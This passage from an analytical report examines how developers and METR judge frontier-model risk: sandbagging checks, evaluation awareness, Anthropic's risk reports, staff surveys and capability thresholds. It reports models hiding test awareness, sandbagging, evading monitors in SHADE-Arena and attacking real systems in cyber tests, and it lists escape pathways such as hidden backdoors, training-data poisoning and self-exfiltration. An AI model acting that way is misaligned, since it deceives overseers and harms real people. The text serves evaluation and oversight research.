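In the earlier calculation for the running example, evaluators thought that 10% of capable models might hide their ability completely, which left a 3.5% chance that a model with a reassuring result was capable. A check for sandbagging with a detection rate of 22% would reduce this only to 3.0%. A rate of 95% would reduce it to 1.2%, about where it stood before anyone considered sandbagging. (Both figures ignore false alarms.)

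The stand-in models also differ from the models people worry about because the red team trained them to underperform, so they did not need to reason about whether to do so. A model that reasons its way to sandbagging might be easier to catch, because its reasoning text could reveal the plan, or harder, because it could adapt to the testers' methods. Taylor and colleagues warn that training may also restore performance more easily in models like theirs.

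### Models that recognise tests

IAPS reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A reviewer who searched the transcripts for remarks about being tested would therefore have missed most of the cases in which the model recognized an evaluation.

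The danger comes from a model that can tell tests from real use. If a model often recognizes tests, that matters less when it suspects a test just as often in real use, because a model that almost always suspects a test never finds it safe to behave differently.

Testers have some protection if a model doesn't always recognise a test. Suppose a model holds back only when it recognises a test, and fails to recognise 20% of tests at random. In five runs of the same puzzle, the chance that it would show its full ability at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But if the puzzle's design reveals that it is a test, the model will recognise it every time, and repeated runs won't help.

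Evaluation awareness can make even an improvement hard to interpret, as a 2026 incident shows. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

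When the institute later replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' behaviour. Either one would lead to fewer attacks in the replay, so repeating it won't show which is right. A more useful experiment would vary how strongly the models suspect a test and keep everything else the same.

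For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran most of its important behavioural tests both with and without adjustments to the model's internal activity meant to suppress the belief that it was being tested. It also filtered out unrealistic scenarios and studied data from real use. Anthropic still called evaluation awareness the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments, though it judged it had managed the risk adequately for that model.

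### Anthropic's February argument

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a short section titled "Could this picture be distorted by sandbagging?" It asks whether Opus 4.6 might have seemed less capable than it was, and its two sentences contain three premises:

- Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 to do well on mathematics and software tasks like those in the capability tests.
- This training makes it unlikely that the model could sandbag on such tasks.
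- Sandbagging is harder to rule out on tests of sabotage ability, but it is still unlikely, because a model trained in this way is unlikely to have dangerous goals.

Anthropic can check its training records to confirm whether the training took place, although outsiders have to take the company's word for it. Experts have to judge whether the training tasks were enough like the tests. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a solution to a given test restored full performance on it, while training on other tests did not, so a loose resemblance may not be enough. However, Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on far more than one example. A developer could avoid most of the dispute by training a copy of the model on a few questions from each important capability test and reporting how much the score changed.

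The argument therefore has to depend more on the premise about dangerous goals. Anthropic gives three reasons for this premise: earlier models showed no warning signs in wide use, training did not reward seeking power, and its researchers found it hard to deliberately produce a model with consistent hidden goals. To check the second, Anthropic asked an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score each training environment from 0 to 100 for incentives to seek power. None scored above 18. Anthropic used a model because it knew of no precise definition that people could apply, so here too some of the evidence came from a closely related model.

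The argument about sabotage tests is also partly circular. In one test, SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.6 had to complete a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic treats this low score as evidence that the model could not hide dangerous goals. But a model with such goals might also have deliberately underperformed on SHADE-Arena, so the score is least reliable if the model does have them, which is when its ability to hide them matters. Anthropic considers deliberate underperformance unlikely because it believes the model probably has no such goals.

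The argument isn't entirely circular, because experience with earlier models is separate evidence. But it is still a weak basis for the judgment, since Anthropic says that none of its main claims can rule out dangerous goals on its own. Anthropic also acknowledges that SHADE-Arena doesn't provide strong evidence and that the model wasn't fine-tuned for the test, so the test may not have elicited the model's full capabilities.

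Anthropic reported that, during training, Opus 4.6's scores fell modestly on two tests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic couldn't explain the falls but did not believe that sandbagging caused them. It may well be right, since scores can fall for many ordinary reasons, but the falls called for a direct check. Training a copy of the model on a few correct answers would have been a better basis for Anthropic's judgment. If the scores had then stayed low, sandbagging would have become much less likely.

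### How well Anthropic's audits caught altered models

The February report includes some evidence on detection rates, from tests of Anthropic's auditing methods on models it had deliberately made misaligned. In one exercise, an automated audit found the problem in seven of ten cases. One of the three failures involved research sandbagging that could pass for ordinary weakness. In another exercise, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage it, but didn't train them in concealment. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and didn't flag either of the two harmless models.

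In another exercise, the audit rated four subtly misaligned models as worse than their ordinary counterparts. A brief manual review then found highly concerning deception in all four, and milder problems in the counterparts.

Anthropic concludes that its methods catch at least the large majority of the behaviours studied. With three misses in ten, the true miss rate could be as high as about 60% at 95% confidence. A single missed case of sandbagging is almost no evidence of how often audits miss sandbagging. All the altered models were also weaker than Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it has improved its methods since then, but hasn't fully retested them on its most capable models, which are the most likely to evade detection.

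### The claim about covert capabilities

Over the following months, Anthropic became less confident. In April it still rated the overall risk from its new model, Mythos Preview, as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and refers to the August 2026 risk report.

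That report, by Anthropic, covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on, for example by sandbagging without being noticed. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the evidence from tests, in which the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only on selected occasions.

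To get from those results to the claim, Anthropic needs several further premises:

| Premise | How someone could check it |
|---|---|
| The models did their best on these tests | Train copies on correct examples and retest them |
| The four abilities cover every serious way to avoid oversight | Ask outside teams to look for others; a judgment about completeness remains |
| A model that fails the tests would also fail against the real monitoring | Have people or models attempt similar actions in the real system without warning its monitors |
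| The monitors cover the places where it matters | Check the records of what they watched |

The premise that models did their best is the most problematic, because a model with strong covert capabilities is also the most able to hide them in a test. Anthropic's list of limitations says that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that evaluation awareness may be more common. It also says that if the claim is false, many of its other claims fail too, which makes the claim decisive in the sense used here. thezvi doubts the value of some of the evidence but still thinks the claim is probably true for now.

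The August report depends on the claim because much of its argument has the form "we looked and found nothing". Anthropic infers that its models don't have serious, widespread hidden misalignment partly from its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests. Both inferences assume that the models couldn't have concealed signs of misalignment.

### When finding nothing is evidence

A search that finds nothing is evidence that nothing is hidden only to the extent that it would have found something hidden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 models have hidden aims, which 80 hide clumsily and 20 hide skilfully. Monitoring catches 95% of the clumsy models but only 5% of the skilful ones, and never raises a false alarm.

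| Type of model | Before monitoring | Still undetected |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden aims | 900 | 900 |
| Hidden aims, clumsy | 80 | 4 |
| Hidden aims, skilful | 20 | 19 |

After a period with no alarm, the chance that a model has hidden aims falls from 10% to 2.5% (23 in 923). This is evidence against hidden aims, but nearly all of it concerns clumsy models. The chance that a model is hiding its aims skilfully rises slightly, from 2.0% to 2.1%. If the 100 models with hidden aims were half clumsy and half skilful, the overall chance after the same period would be 5.3%. How reassuring the lack of an alarm is depends on how many models could hide their aims skilfully, and we can't learn that from the lack of an alarm itself.

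Anthropic's best reply is that skill at hiding should develop gradually. Before a model could hide its aims perfectly, somewhat weaker models should try and fail, and someone would notice. Anthropic finds it very unlikely that models at or below the current frontier would become that careful without any such failures first. This argument is reasonable when each model is only a little better than the last, but weaker after a big step. Anthropic described a larger jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between its later models, and its August report lists a sudden change with scale as a limitation.

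The argument also depends on people noticing the failures. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access by mistake. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found the missing transcripts and a fourth incident.

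The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and took place in January, the month before Anthropic published its risk report on that model. The report said that extensive testing had found no evidence of dangerous goals, which was accurate as far as Anthropic knew and may still be true. Anthropic judged that the models in all four incidents had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it found no attempt at concealment. The seven-month delay in discovery is more worrying because no model had tried to hide what it did.

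Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious. Finding the known cases is a useful check, but by the same calculation as before, four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside company, so the search may be worse at finding incidents of a different kind.

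The UK AI Security Institute handled a similar problem well when it built an automated monitor to find models cheating on its tests. It ran the monitor on cases of cheating that people had already found, used the results to estimate how much it missed, and reported its counts as lower bounds. Readers can then judge roughly how much to trust the monitor when it finds no cheating.

### METR's October review

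METR's staff reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in October 2026, using only Anthropic's internal version. Their best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

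They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers and Anthropic therefore gave the same rating for different reasons, and those reasons matter more than the shared rating. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, the argument gets weaker with each more capable model, even if nothing else changes. And if the methods might not detect a higher risk, readers would learn little from another "low" rating based on the same methods.

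If the conclusion rests on the model's limited general ability, sandbagging is still a concern, but it is easier to assess. A model may be able to do badly on purpose in one sabotage test, but to hide its general ability it would have to underperform in ordinary work for many users and in training that rewards success. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong, ignored useful tools and accidentally deleted files, often in the kinds of work where its training had focused most on good performance. Such everyday mistakes are better evidence of a real limit than one low score on a test the model may have recognised.

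In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the difficulty extends beyond one company's report. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on companies' alignment tests. In her view, people can't develop safety standards while they have to rely on opaque judgment.

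### What judgment may fill

An expert can reasonably judge how likely a model is to have a motive for sandbagging, given how the developer trained it and how similar models have behaved. That judgment can supply the starting probability in a calculation like the one above. It shouldn't also determine how much to trust the tests, as it does for the sabotage tests in the February argument, because one mistake would then affect both the starting probability and the evidence meant to correct it.

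The claim that "our methods would have found it" is about how often a method works, so it needs a test that measures the detection rate. The auditing games show how badly people can do at a task like this, even with good tools and several weeks of work. For the rate to mean much, a separate team should prepare the models, and the reviewers should not know which are harmless. The reviewers should use the same methods and have the same time as in a real review. The developer should then publish the number of models, the misses and the false alarms. If only a few models were tested, the developer should use the lowest detection rate compatible with the results, not the observed one.

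Preparing 59 sandbagging models would be expensive, but a developer can combine results from several exercises if the methods and models are similar enough. It can also test fewer models and accept a lower detection rate. If a method caught all 14 sandbagging models in a test, the developer could be 95% confident that its detection rate is at least 81%. In the running example, that would cut the remaining chance from 3.5% to about 1.6%.

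No exercise can show that models trained to hide their abilities resemble a model that does so for its own reasons, because there are too few confirmed cases of the second kind to compare them with. Someone has to judge whether they do, and the safety argument should say who made that judgment and give their reasons. Since the judgment may be wrong, the decision to release shouldn't depend on it alone. The developer could add safeguards that would still work if the model had the ability in question, or assume that the model has it. Assuming so would follow the FAA's practice with claims of independence, in which the agency counts unresolved doubt against the design.

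If correct solutions to the test exist, a developer can train a copy of the model on some of them and rely less on expert judgment. But the blue team got its solutions from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the ones being tested. A developer testing its most capable model may have no stronger model, and would then need skilled people to write the solutions. If no person or other model can do the task, the developer has no source of correct solutions.

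## Judging that a model is below a capability threshold

In the running example, 6 puzzles is well short of 14, so experts have little to judge about whether the model is below the threshold. Developers of the most capable models are less able to make such clear comparisons, because their models now get close to full marks on many of the tests meant to show that an ability is absent. These developers have started asking their own staff instead.

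### Tests that have reached their ceiling

A test can show that a model is below a threshold only if a model at the threshold would score clearly higher. Suppose a model that could do a junior researcher's job would solve 38 of 40 tasks, but a model that is good only at short, well-defined tasks would too. A score of 20 would then show that a model can't do the job, but a score of 38 wouldn't show whether it can.

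Anthropic had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company grades its safeguards in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Opus 4.6 had those of ASL-3. If the model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, it would need the stricter ASL-4. In its risk report, Anthropic listed three automated tests of research ability:

| Test | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 45 hard problems from a public software benchmark | Solved about 21 on average |
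| Improving machine-learning code and training small models | At or near the ceiling on most tasks |
| Scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects | 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the ability |

Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, above the test's threshold of 0.6, so Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out that the model could do a researcher's job. The score doesn't prove that it could. The test's designer had chosen the threshold by judgment, and a threshold of 0.65 would have given Anthropic a reassuring result from the same data. Scores on the software benchmark could still rise, but fixing known bugs is only part of a researcher's work.

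Outside evaluators have the same difficulty. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long skilled people take) that the model completes at a given success rate. According to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, Anthropic's Mythos was already too capable for METR's method to measure reliably at a 50% success rate. It was still measurable at 80%, and at 95% no model scored well. Requiring a higher success rate keeps a test useful for longer, but someone then has to judge how reliable a model must be before it is dangerous. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

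### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether, within three months, modest improvements to scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic deliberately included people who worked on infrastructure and maintenance. They drew partly on experience with earlier versions of the model.

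In the risk report, Anthropic said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Staff had said that it couldn't manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and lacked the context about the organisation needed to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that spread may be real because their jobs differ, but it is very wide for people judging the same model at the same company.

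The first round of answers had been less reassuring. Eleven of the 16 people chose the lowest answer on offer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of them then said "unlikely". The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

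Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 but that its system for making such decisions had broken down. (He is the blogger thezvi, mentioned earlier.)

### The faults METR found

METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the survey in detail. METR called a fault significant if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and critical if it would probably change the conclusion. METR found no critical faults.

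| Fault | METR's rating | METR's proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant | Offer "below 1%", or accept any percentage |
| Staff may be poorly calibrated about what AI can do for them | Significant | Describe their access to the model, and track other indicators, such as algorithmic efficiency |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant | Report 15 answers and one non-answer |
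| The wording suggested which answer Anthropic expected | Minor | Use neutral wording |
| Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk | Minor | None |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Survey more people |

The scale is the clearest of these faults. If all 16 people had put the chance that the model could replace a researcher at 40%, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and the published result would have been the same as if they had all put it at 0.1%. Anthropic used this result to support the claim that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

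Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and wrote at the top that it was a main input for ruling ASL-4 in or out. The key question was under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff therefore knew which answer would spare the company stricter safeguards. METR didn't object to Anthropic stating the survey's purpose, but thought the wording could make people understate the model's abilities.

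Anthropic followed up with only five of the 16 people, so the follow-up could change the result in just one direction. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, if several of the five had misread the question, some of the other 11 probably had too, and Anthropic didn't check. It would have been fairer to contact all 16, or a random few from each group.

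METR was right to treat the sample size as a minor problem. If the 16 had been a random sample and had all answered "unlikely", up to 17% of staff might still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. A bigger survey would reduce that figure, but it wouldn't correct an error that most staff share. METR's trials with software developers, described earlier, are a reason to expect such errors. METR especially doubted that people who had hardly used a model could judge how much its performance might improve with better tools.

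METR also found two significant gaps in the argument Anthropic built on the survey. First, AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. Second, Anthropic's conclusion covered research in every field, but it used AI research as an early proxy for the rest. METR thought AI research would probably come first, but Anthropic had given no argument for this.

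### Why METR still agreed

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. It agreed because its own evaluations showed that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in the fields that matter, and because nobody had credibly reported the model doing so after months of public use. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how its staff used the model.

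Anthropic's judgment was therefore probably correct, but some of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic released the model. A company that keeps a model for its own research has no public use to learn from.

### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

Anthropic has since changed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version in its July 2026 policy, which has two conditions:

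- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in AI capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

This covers METR's example of a large speed-up without full automation. Anthropic regards the doubling as a possible early warning. As quoted by thezvi, Anthropic is most concerned about runaway progress, equivalent to increasing computing power at least a thousandfold within a year.

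In its August risk report, Anthropic maintained that the pace had not yet doubled but added, according to SiliconANGLE, that "we are less confident in this assessment". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says confidence fell because the company's best task-based tests had reached their ceiling.

Anthropic had a newer test, CoBench, in which models try to find the root cause of problems that its staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thought a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score 85%. This is better evidence than a saturated test because a higher score is still possible. But the 85% mark is for full substitution, while the threshold is about the pace of progress, which could double long before any model reached 85%.

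Pace is also slow to measure. Suppose progress doubles in speed on 1 January, and evaluators compare the last 12 months with the old rate. After *m* months, they will measure a pace of

1 + *m*/12

times the old one. On 1 July they will get 1.5, and they won't get 2 until the end of the year. Allowing Anthropic to act on what it expects, as the July policy does, makes up for this delay, but an expectation is a judgment.

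### What staff estimates imply about the pace

Staff estimates of their own productivity are available sooner. Cotra's model can convert them into a pace of progress. AI capabilities improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, making researchers *u* times as fast makes methods improve √*u* times as fast. If better methods account for a share *s* of ordinary progress, and computing power grows as before, then

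pace = 1 + *s*(√*u* − 1).

Cotra thinks methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, which implies that *s* is between a half and two-thirds. Applying the formula to three estimates by Anthropic's staff gives:

| Staff estimate | Speed-up claimed | Implied pace |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, median of 16 people, February 2026 | 2 times | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Mythos Preview, median of 130 people, March 2026 | 4 times | 1.5 to 1.7 |
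| Internal models, informal reports, autumn 2026 | 12 times | 2.2 to 2.6 |

The March figure is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The three groups answered different questions, and producing more output isn't the same as doing research faster. Cotra adds that good ideas get harder to find, so sustaining a doubled pace requires a speed-up that keeps growing.

If staff in the autumn were overestimating by a factor of two, the true speed-up would be 6 times, and the implied pace would fall to between 1.7 and 2.0. Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold would then depend on how well calibrated its staff were. The March poll was eight times as large as the February survey, but polling more people can't establish how well calibrated they are.

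### METR's November review

In November, METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high.

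The public estimates of the pace are close to two. They use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the estimate was about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's system cards and rose to about 1.9 when newer internal models were included. An outsider who can test only released models would therefore underestimate the pace.

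These estimates are also very uncertain. METR made its own estimate of the pace in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the wider assessment that included its November review. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. The public figures aren't enough to determine which of them is right.

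People also disagree about the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason at length. AI agents were not yet good enough at coding to explain that speedup. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so the same kind of training may have taken effect later there. According to Lorica, METR tentatively thinks that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR therefore partly agrees with nostalgebraist about how the acceleration began.

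The exact wording of the threshold matters. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. For AI alone to double it, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one. But the policy, as Cotra describes it, requires only that automation be a plausible cause of the doubling. Under that wording, nostalgebraist's explanation would have to make automation an implausible cause, and it doesn't.

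### When judgment is enough to activate safeguards

An asymmetric rule would handle this kind of uncertainty better. An expert's judgment that a model may have crossed a threshold would be enough to activate safeguards. To leave them off, the developer would need a measurement whose whole range of uncertainty lies below the threshold, not just an expert's judgment that the model is below it.

One reason to treat a judgment that a model is safe differently from a judgment that it may be dangerous is that missing a dangerous model usually does far more harm than adding safeguards to a harmless one. Another is that companies have a commercial interest in releasing models quickly. Bias in a company's favour could explain why its employees judge a model safe, but not why they report that it may be dangerous.

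Anthropic followed such a rule for biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In a trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. A control group with only the internet scored 25%, while people who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. This was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for ASL-3 safeguards, and every plan made with Opus 4 contained critical failures. Anthropic activated the safeguards anyway because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

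The margins of error support that decision. The score with Opus 4 was 63%, plus or minus 13 points, so the ratio could be from 2.0 to 3.0, a range that includes the threshold. The score with Sonnet 4 was 42%, plus or minus 11 points, which gives a ratio of 1.2 to 2.1. These ranges ignore the control group's margin of error. Anthropic left Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards, which the measurement justified in this case.

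OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. It treated the system as highly capable in biology and activated the matching safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Anthropic was less cautious with Opus 4.6 nine months later. In 2025 it had activated safeguards after a result about 10% below the threshold. In 2026, after a result slightly above the rule-out line, it ran a survey and used it to justify not applying most of ASL-4. Its one precaution was a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic could fairly reply that 0.6 was a cautious line and that a model slightly above it might still be far from replacing a researcher. But that would have been a reason to build a harder test, and the survey was a poor substitute.

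Under the asymmetric rule, the research-acceleration threshold would count as crossed by October 2026 at the latest. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes 2, so the measurement can't justify leaving safeguards off. METR's view that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold is enough to activate them.

The rule only helps if the safeguards are ready and work. For this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, complete logs of its AI development for AI systems to analyse, systematic alignment assessments, and better internal testing of its safeguards. In August, thezvi thought the company was not close to finishing all of this. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic had only recently discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to block help with biological and chemical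 weapons.

### What false alarms cost

The main objection to the asymmetric rule is that it would put safeguards on many harmless models. How much this matters depends on the costs. Suppose safeguards cost *c*, a dangerous model without them would cause a loss *L*, and safeguards would prevent the whole loss. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, safeguards are worth having when

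*p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*.

If we know only that *p* is below 50%, leaving safeguards off is clearly justified only if the loss would be at most twice the cost of the safeguards. An answer of "below 1%" would justify it for losses of up to 100 times that cost. METR's proposed change to the scale would therefore have made the survey much more useful for this decision, if the answers were well calibrated.

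In an invented example, 100 models are near a threshold and 10 of them are over it. Experts recognise 7 of these 10 but wrongly suspect 9 of the 90 harmless models. Tests that still work clear 45 of the harmless models and mistakenly clear 1 of the dangerous ones.

| What can justify leaving safeguards off | Dangerous models without safeguards | Harmless models with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgment | 3 | 9 |
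| Tests that still work | 1 | 45 |
| Tests that have reached their ceiling and clear nothing | 0 | 90 |

Requiring working tests adds 36 false alarms and prevents 2 misses, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm. Once the tests have reached their ceiling, the rule adds 81 false alarms and prevents 3 misses, and the ratio rises to 27. The asymmetric rule therefore adds more false alarms for each miss it prevents as tests reach their ceiling, which gives developers a reason to pay for harder tests.

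A ratio of 27 is easy to accept for a weapon that could start a pandemic. For milder harms, the developer would need to estimate the ratio. This rule would probably have produced a false alarm for Opus 4.6, since METR's later evidence suggests the model was below the threshold.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on which safeguards it triggers. Biology classifiers can block legitimate scientists, so Anthropic manually vets some users and exempts them. Better security and more complete logs of the company's own research cost money and may slow its staff down, but they don't restrict users. A developer can therefore tolerate more false alarms about research acceleration than about biology.

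Too many false alarms could also discredit the thresholds, and developers might respond by raising them. thezvi accepts that developers must sometimes be able to relax a rule, because otherwise they would never adopt a strict one. But he thinks they should require much better evidence for this than they do now, especially when a model is waiting for release. He also wants them to make real sacrifices to honour a threshold, even when they think the case shouldn't count. A developer could apply any relaxed threshold only to later models, so that the change can't affect the result for the model it is about to release.

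It also matters how many people must say that a model has crossed a threshold before the developer activates safeguards. If each of 16 employees had a 5% chance of wrongly saying so, and their errors were independent, at least one would make this mistake in 56% of surveys, but five or more would in only about one survey in 1,200. If the question were unclear and each person had a 20% chance of misreading it as an easier one, five or more would misread it in about one survey in five. A developer should therefore test the wording on a few people first and fix the number of answers that will activate safeguards before seeing any results. Anthropic had not fixed this number in advance, so it could still decide what the answers meant after five people had given a worrying one.

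## Judging that the list of dangers is complete and the risk acceptable

A harder test can often settle whether a model is below a threshold. No test can settle two other claims in the running example: that the developer's threat model includes every important danger, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. Both depend on judgment, but they need different judges. People who know the system, and critics who try to prove them wrong, are well placed to judge whether a danger is missing. Their knowledge can't settle whether the risk is acceptable, because that depends on values.

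### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient". The threat model in question has eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. As thezvi lists them, the model could:

1. do poor work on safety research in general
2. undermine particular pieces of safety research
3. hide backdoors in code to help future misaligned models
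4. poison future models' training data
5. copy itself out of the company and operate on its own
6. keep running inside the company without permission
7. undermine research at other AI developers
8. undermine decisions in major governments

Anthropic argues that each pathway is unlikely or that it would probably stop the harm in time. But the total risk has two parts:

total risk = risk from the eight pathways + risk from everything else.

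Arguments about the eight pathways can only reduce the risk from those pathways. The risk from other pathways is small only if the threat model is sufficient. Anthropic devotes about two pages to that claim and nine to the claim that its models lack strong covert capabilities. Its list of limitations has four headings, and none is about a missing pathway.

The list has also changed several times. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report lists nine pathways. There were eight in February 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, has six numbered pathways and an added section on others. Some of these changes may just be regrouping, and it is good that the list gets revised, but a reader has little reason to treat the August version as final.

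thezvi considers the list useful and necessary but doesn't accept that ruling out these eight pathways rules out everything else. A developer designs its safeguards with the listed dangers in mind, so their success against those dangers is weak evidence about any others. A fairer test would use dangers the designers hadn't seen. The developer could fix its safeguards, ask an outside team to write new pathways, and count how many the safeguards would stop. If they stopped all of 14, the rate would again be at least 81% at 95% confidence, but only for dangers that such a team would think of.

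### Ways to look for a missing danger

Systematic hazard analysis makes engineers consider failures they might not think of unprompted. In one method, systems-theoretic process analysis, they list the actions that keep a system safe. For each action, they ask what would happen if it were not taken, if it were taken when it shouldn't be, if it came too early, too late or in the wrong order, and if it stopped too soon or went on too long. For example, by asking what would happen if a test were not cut off from the internet, they would see that it could be online without anyone knowing. But analyzing a large system this way produces hundreds of possible failures, and someone has to judge which ones deserve attention.

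Two teams can also draw up lists separately and use the overlap to estimate how many pathways both missed, as with the hacking puzzles. If one team finds 8 pathways and the other 10, with 6 in common, they have found 12 between them. The estimated total is 8 × 10 ÷ 6, or about 13, which suggests they missed about one. Teams that have read the same papers will overlap more, which makes the estimate too low, so a fraud investigator may be a more useful addition than another AI researcher.

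Outside reviewers sometimes find gaps, as METR did in Anthropic's February argument about automated research. Comparing companies may also help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined a single danger, AI agents running without authorisation, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

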